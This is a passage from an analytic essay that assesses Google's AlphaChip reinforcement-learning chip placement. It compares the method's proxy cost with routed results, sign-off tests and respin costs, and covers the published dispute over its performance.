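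The reply also argues that many fields have made progress despite similar difficulties. In the comments, Wentworth mostly disagrees. He says that successful fields have ways to avoid these difficulties, such as markets in which enough customers can recognize a bad product, and that fields without such feedback mostly stagnate or end up "faking it".

Wentworth's answer helps separate engineering failures that iteration can fix from those it may hide. An airline can measure how much fuel an aircraft burns and complain if it burns more than the manufacturer promised. But the buyer of a pump can't see whether its casing will crack in ten years, so the manufacturer may get no useful complaint until many pumps are old.

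### What correction needs from an organization

Engineers need failure records to tell a new problem from an old one in another form. Each record should include the design, the version of the evaluator that scored it, the predicted and measured results, the suspected cause, the repair and the result of the next search. Without consistent records of each kind of failure, the team can't calculate a Good–Turing estimate. Managers should avoid rewarding people for reporting fewer failures, since that would recreate the problem with the executive's dashboard.

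Yeh's paper is a good model for recording changes. Yeh set the procedure before running the optimizers and labelled everything added later. In the original comparison, Yeh's own search method did better than an established one. Yeh then found that the two methods' results had been reported differently, and the advantage disappeared when they were reported the same way. The paper gives both comparisons, so readers can see what the correction changed.

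Somebody also needs the authority to stop using the evaluator, not only to reject the design that exposed its fault. If an optimizer produces 200 designs a week and the diagnosis takes three weeks, the faulty evaluator will score another 600 designs in the meantime. The person with this authority should not depend on the team's output for a bonus or promotion.

The organization also needs a way to recall products that the faulty evaluator helped to approve. To do that, it must be able to list every approved design that the faulty version scored, including those that have not failed yet. Otherwise it could fix the evaluator for future products but leave the same flaw in products already in use.

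## A full assessment of machine-learned chip placement

Google has used reinforcement learning to place blocks on chips it manufactured. Outside researchers have compared the method's score with the finished layouts, so the method is a good case for applying every check in turn.

### The task and its proxy

A chip contains large blocks called *macros*, mostly memories, and many small logic gates called *standard cells*. The connections between them are fixed before placement begins. Someone has to decide where each macro goes. Software then places the standard cells and *routes* the chip, which means drawing the wires. Poor placement makes signals travel further, which can slow the chip and make it use more power.

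Google's method, now called AlphaChip, works like this:

1. The software divides the chip area into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters.
2. A neural network puts the macros on the grid one at a time.
3. A quick calculation positions the clusters by pulling connected parts together and pushing overlapping ones apart.
4. The software calculates the proxy for the complete layout, and training adjusts the network to lower it.

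Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, reconstructed parts of this calculation that Google had not published as readable code. They used

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

To calculate wirelength, the software draws the smallest rectangle around the ends of each connection and adds its width to its height. It then averages these sums over all connections and scales the result to the size of the chip. Density is the average crowding in the fullest 10% of grid cells, and congestion is the average demand for wiring space in the worst 5%.

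Google's first paper on the method, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), describes the output of a commercial design tool as the true reward. But *On Joint Learning for Solving Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2021) points out that such a tool takes several hours per layout, while training needs thousands of examples.

The proxy doesn't measure timing. Suppose one layout has ten connections of 1 mm each, and another has nine of 0.8 mm and one of 2 mm. The second has less wire in total (9.2 mm against 10), but if the long connection lies on the chip's slowest path, the chip must run more slowly. The proxy also leaves out the detours that real wires make, and the area and power used by the extra gates that software inserts to speed up late signals.

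### The AlphaChip dispute

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) reported that its method took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Cheng and colleagues tested Google's public code in 2023. On large designs with many macros, human experts produced better layouts than the code did, as measured after routing. Simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse layout, reached a lower proxy cost than Google's code in four of six cases.

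In *The False Dawn* (2023), Markov combined these results with an unpublished evaluation from inside Google and concluded that the method lagged behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. He published a later version in November 2024 as *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*.

Google's fullest reply, *That Chip Has Sailed*, came the same month. In it, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) object that Cheng and colleagues skipped *pre-training*, in which the network practises on other chip blocks, and stopped training too early. They add that the team used half as many graphics processors as Google had and a twentieth as many processes to gather training experience, and that its test chips used outdated manufacturing technology.

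Markov also alleged research misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. They say he didn't disclose that he had co-written the unpublished evaluation or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. By their account, *Nature* investigated, ran a second peer review and published an addendum in September 2024 that upheld the paper.

Cheng and colleagues then repeated their work in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. They used Google's pre-trained network, about ten times as many experience-gathering processes and twice as many training rounds as before, and 7-nanometre chip designs. They again found that simulated annealing and human experts did better overall than reinforcement learning.

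| Disagreement | What it concerns | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Does a lower proxy cost mean a better chip? | The proxy | Both sides accept that the measured correlation is weak, but disagree about how much this matters |
| Does AlphaChip beat people and other software? | Baselines | No in the main public tests, yes in Google's private ones |
| Did the critics train it properly? | Reproducibility | The updated study answers most objections, though with half the computing hardware that *Nature* describes |
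| Did it depend on an earlier placement by a commercial tool? | Reproducibility | The 2023 tests found up to 10% less wire with one, but Google's test and the updated study found no benefit |
| Do the test chips resemble modern ones? | Baselines and the proxy's weights | Better since the 7-nanometre tests, but Google's own blocks remain private |

Google's best evidence is a blind study from May 2020. Engineers ranked anonymized layouts of 20 blocks from Google's AI chips (TPUs) by their final measurements, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied, and it produced the best layout more often than human experts did. The study compares finished layouts instead of proxy costs, but outsiders can't check the results. Goldie and colleagues say that software licences forbid publishing such comparisons. Communications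 of the ACM asked Google for benchmark results and didn't receive any.

### How far the proxy departs from the finished layout

The updated study includes MemPool Group, a design with 324 macros. AlphaChip's layout had the lowest proxy cost of all those tested, but the commercial and human layouts were better on every final measurement.

| | AlphaChip | Commercial placer | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
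| Proxy cost | 1.063 | 1.541 | 1.614 |
| Wire after routing | 27.2 m | 23.3 m | 24.6 m |
| Power | 1,402 mW | 1,343 mW | 1,354 mW |
| Delay of the latest signal beyond its deadline | 122 ps | 88 ps | 84 ps |
| Total delay of all late signals | 629 ns | 225 ns | 193 ns |

AlphaChip's score advantage of 0.48 over the commercial placer came from lower density (0.29) and lower congestion (0.20), minus 0.01 lost on wirelength. The ranking also depends on the weights. The *Nature* paper gives weights of 0.01 for density and congestion. With those, the commercial layout would score slightly better (0.090 against 0.092), although AlphaChip would then have searched for a different layout.

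This is a mild form of proxy gaming. The search found layouts whose proxy scores overstate their quality relative to human layouts, but nothing as absurd as ShapeBench's estate car. In the 2023 tests on a smaller processor called Ariane, however, AlphaChip's layout had the best final timing of the six, even though simulated annealing had a lower proxy cost.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how well the proxy ranks AlphaChip's layouts. They used the Kendall rank correlation, τ, which compares every pair of layouts. Ignoring ties, the layout with the lower proxy cost is also better on the final measurement with probability (1 + τ)/2, which is one half for a useless proxy.

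| Final measurement | 2023: 15 layouts, 45 nm | Updated study: 30 layouts, 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Wire after routing | 63% | 70% |
| Power | 52% | 66% |
| Delay of the latest signal | 60% | 53% |
| Total delay of late signals | 52% | 55% |

Goldie and colleagues reply that the 2023 correlations were mostly positive and that machine learning often uses loosely correlated proxies. They also object that the study kept only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, which excluded most of the results. Including poor layouts might well raise the correlation, but the proxy's ranking of the best-scoring layouts is what matters here.

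A better objection is that these samples are small. With 15 layouts, a useless proxy would often get 40% to 60% of pairs right, so the 2023 figures are hardly distinguishable from chance. With 30 layouts, the results are fairly clear for wire and power but not for timing.

The updated study also lists nine repeated runs on the same 7-nanometre version of Ariane, in which the proxy did much better. The layout with the lowest proxy cost also had the least total delay, and the two measurements ranked 31 of the 36 possible pairs of layouts (86%) the same way. This is hard to reconcile with the 55% from the larger sample. The proxy may rank AlphaChip's own layouts fairly well in some conditions while underrating layouts that people or other software make differently.

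Even among those nine runs, the total delay ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, although proxy costs ranged only from 0.934 to 0.965.

### Sign-off tests

A layout has to pass tests known as *sign-off* before a company sends it to the factory. These tests examine the detailed layout and don't use AlphaChip's proxy.

| Test | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Design-rule check | Whether the factory can print the shapes reliably | A printable layout of the wrong circuit |
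| Layout versus schematic | Whether the wires connect the parts as the circuit diagram specifies | Mistakes in the diagram |
| Static timing analysis | Whether signals arrive in time under specified conditions | Wrong delay data or wrongly specified deadlines |
| Power analysis | Whether every part gets enough voltage and no wire carries too much current | Workloads heavier than those simulated |

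The 2023 tests include a failure that such a check would catch. On the 45-nanometre version of MemPool Group, AlphaChip again had the lowest proxy cost, but its routed layout broke design rules in about 5,000 places. Simulated annealing's layout broke them in about 45,000, while the human and commercial layouts had no violations. The proxy includes congestion partly to avoid layouts that are hard to route, but actually routing the layouts was a much more reliable test.

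A layout also fails timing sign-off if any signal is late. In the 45-nanometre tests of Ariane, each clock cycle lasted 1.3 nanoseconds, and the most delayed signal in AlphaChip's layout arrived 79 picoseconds late. Engineers would have had to fix that signal's path or run the chip at about 725 megahertz instead of 769.

Sign-off is a more independent check on AlphaChip than on the software that finishes the layout. Routing and timing tools generally use the same data on how long each gate takes, so an error in that data can pass through both. In the public comparisons, the commercial placer and the tool that measured the final layouts both came from Cadence. Shared assumptions may have favoured that placer, but they wouldn't easily explain why the human layouts also did well.

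Sign-off also tests only whether a layout meets its requirements. If MemPool's power limit were 1,450 milliwatts, AlphaChip's layout would pass, and sign-off would not reveal that it used 4% more power than the commercial one. Flynn called this loss regret, and engineers can find it only by making another layout with a different method. An ordinary company therefore needs a strong baseline as much as the researchers do.

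AlphaChip's training uses only the proxy, so sign-off results can affect the search only if engineers use them to adjust the proxy's weights. In newer placers, more test results may reach the search. *EGGPlacer* (2026) describes LaMPlace, which learns surrogate models of placement measurements and uses them to guide the placement of each macro. If the surrogate learns from routed layouts, routing is no longer a held-back test.

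### What a redesign costs

Most placement faults show up within hours or days, when engineers route the layout and run sign-off. If a fault gets past those checks, the next good chance to find it is on *first silicon*, the first chips back from the factory. The company then has to correct the design and manufacture the chip again, called a *respin*.

Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), conducted with Wilson Research Group, surveyed 320 people who work on custom chips and 284 who work on FPGAs, chips whose logic can be reconfigured after manufacture. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Siemens's Harry Foster reports that only 5% of the custom-chip respondents succeeded on first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. Most needed several rounds of manufacturing before production.

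A respin shows that testing before use worked, because engineers found the fault before customers received the chip, but it is also an expensive failure. Companies rarely publish what respins cost, and the amount varies widely. As a rough guide, a complete set of *masks*, the stencils that print a chip's layers, can cost well over ten million dollars for the most advanced processes, and manufacturing typically takes around three months. Correcting the design and testing the new chips add to that time.

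The delay can cost more than the masks. Suppose new masks cost $15 million, 100 engineers each cost $25,000 a month, and the company loses $20 million in profit for every month the product is late. A four-month respin then costs $15 million for masks, $10 million for engineers and $80 million in lost profit, for a total of $105 million.

Placement faults are among the more expensive to fix. Engineers can sometimes repair a logic error by changing only the wiring layers, which takes a few new masks. Moving a macro also moves its transistors, so that usually takes almost a full set.

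A placement fault that got past all of these checks would be in every chip made from the design, like the Pentium's faulty table. Goldie and colleagues say that Google sent 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts to manufacture in three successive TPU generations. The more likely harm is a small inefficiency repeated across many chips. If a design drew 4% more power than it needed, chips drawing a total of 100 megawatts would waste almost 4 megawatts for as long as they ran.

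Google seems to have been cautious about relying on the score. Goldie and colleagues write that they worked for a long time to earn the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the measurements.

### Who has time to check the layouts

Computers can test layouts with little human help. If routing takes eight hours, ten copies of the software running continuously can route 210 layouts a week, far more than the handful of finished layouts a team normally considers for each block. By the earlier capacity calculation, engineers could then properly examine the few with the best routed results.

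After moving a macro, engineers have to repeat the timing and power checks and confirm that the connections are unchanged. They don't have to repeat all of the *functional verification*, which checks that the logic behaves as intended, because the move doesn't change what the chip is supposed to compute.

Most of the difficulty nevertheless appears in functional verification. The survey found that verification takes about half of project time and that most projects are late. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* explains that even if every block passes its own tests, the product can still fail when software, power management and real workloads interact. Different teams may have checked these separately. A perfect placement test wouldn't find such faults.

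Production faults in FPGAs have also risen, according to the survey, so not every failure ends in the laboratory.

AI tools now do some of this checking too. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of its 604 participants use AI in verification beyond trials or pilot projects, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated. Neither figure measures how often the tools catch a fault or how many engineers use AI for placement.

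The survey should carry limited weight. Participants reported their own results, and Siemens, which sells verification tools, has a commercial interest in the subject. If all 320 custom-chip participants answered the question about first silicon, 5% is only 16 people. The fall from 14.4% would be too large to attribute to chance if the 2024 sample was about the same size, but the two samples might have contained different kinds of project. The 2026 sample has many people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are especially complex.

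The study doesn't attribute the decline to AI. Foster lists logic errors as a major contributor to respins, alongside firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing. Bad placement could contribute to power and timing faults, but the published summaries don't report how often it did.

### After approval and repair

A layout doesn't change after the chip is manufactured, so AlphaChip avoids the main difficulty with learned controllers. The placer is less predictable. Cheng and colleagues trained it twice on the same computer, with the same design and random seed, and one run succeeded while the other failed. A company may not be able to recreate a layout or the trained network, so it has to keep both if it wants to investigate a fault later.

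Before manufacture, engineers can reduce the effect of a bad proxy by routing several layouts and choosing the best. In the nine repeated runs on Ariane, this would have reduced the total delay from an average of 160 nanoseconds to 60. This method can't find a layout that the search never produced, so at least one candidate should come from a person or from different software.

Repairing the proxy itself is harder. Goldie and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights of the density and congestion terms for older manufacturing processes, but the new weights would need their own held-back test. Between the two studies by Cheng and colleagues, the proxy's correlation with routed wire length improved, but its correlation with the delay of the latest-arriving signal got worse. Both Google's software and the manufacturing process changed between the studies, so the comparison can't show whether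 the software updates helped.

*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists factors that matter besides wirelength, including power delivery, electrical behaviour and the space around macros, and proposes learning the reward from expert layouts. That might capture preferences nobody has written down, but a search can exploit errors in a learned reward too. *See it to Place it* (2026), which uses vision-language models to improve placements, still aims to minimize wirelength.

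### Findings and confidence

On this evidence, sign-off keeps AlphaChip's proxy gaming mostly local and visible, and engineers can correct it cheaply before manufacture. The main remaining risk is a chip that meets all its requirements but is inefficient.

| Check | Finding | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the error | The proxy can prefer a layout that is worse on every final measurement | MemPool Group results from Cheng and colleagues | High that it happens, low on how often |
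| Independence of the tests | Sign-off doesn't use the proxy, but shares delay data and deadlines with routing tools | Standard design practice, design-rule violations in the 2023 tests | High for routing faults, medium for timing |
| Searching against the test | AlphaChip's training doesn't consult sign-off, though engineers may pass on results | AlphaChip's reward calculation | Medium, and lower for placers that learn from final results |
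| Speed of feedback | Hours or days for most layout faults, months for faults that appear only in silicon | Routing times, usual manufacturing times | High |
| Stakes per design | Every chip shares the layout, and the likely losses are power, speed or a respin | Google's account of its TPUs, estimated respin costs | Medium |
| Reviewer capacity | Enough for layouts, but strained for whole chips | Capacity calculation, Siemens EDA survey | Medium for layouts, low for the cause of the strain |
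| Behaviour after approval | The layout stays fixed | The nature of the product | High |
| Repair | Cheap before manufacture and expensive afterwards, with no proven general fix for the proxy | Repeated runs, respin costs | Medium |

If Google repeated its blind study in public, with modern blocks and current commercial tools, the result could settle whether AlphaChip is worth using. It wouldn't change the safety assessment much, because even a mediocre layout has to pass sign-off.

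The conclusion would change if several AlphaChip layouts passed sign-off and then failed in manufactured chips for the same reason. That would mean the search was finding errors that the sign-off tests share. Neither Goldie and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues report such a case, but no chips were manufactured in the public tests, and chip companies seldom publish the causes of their respins.
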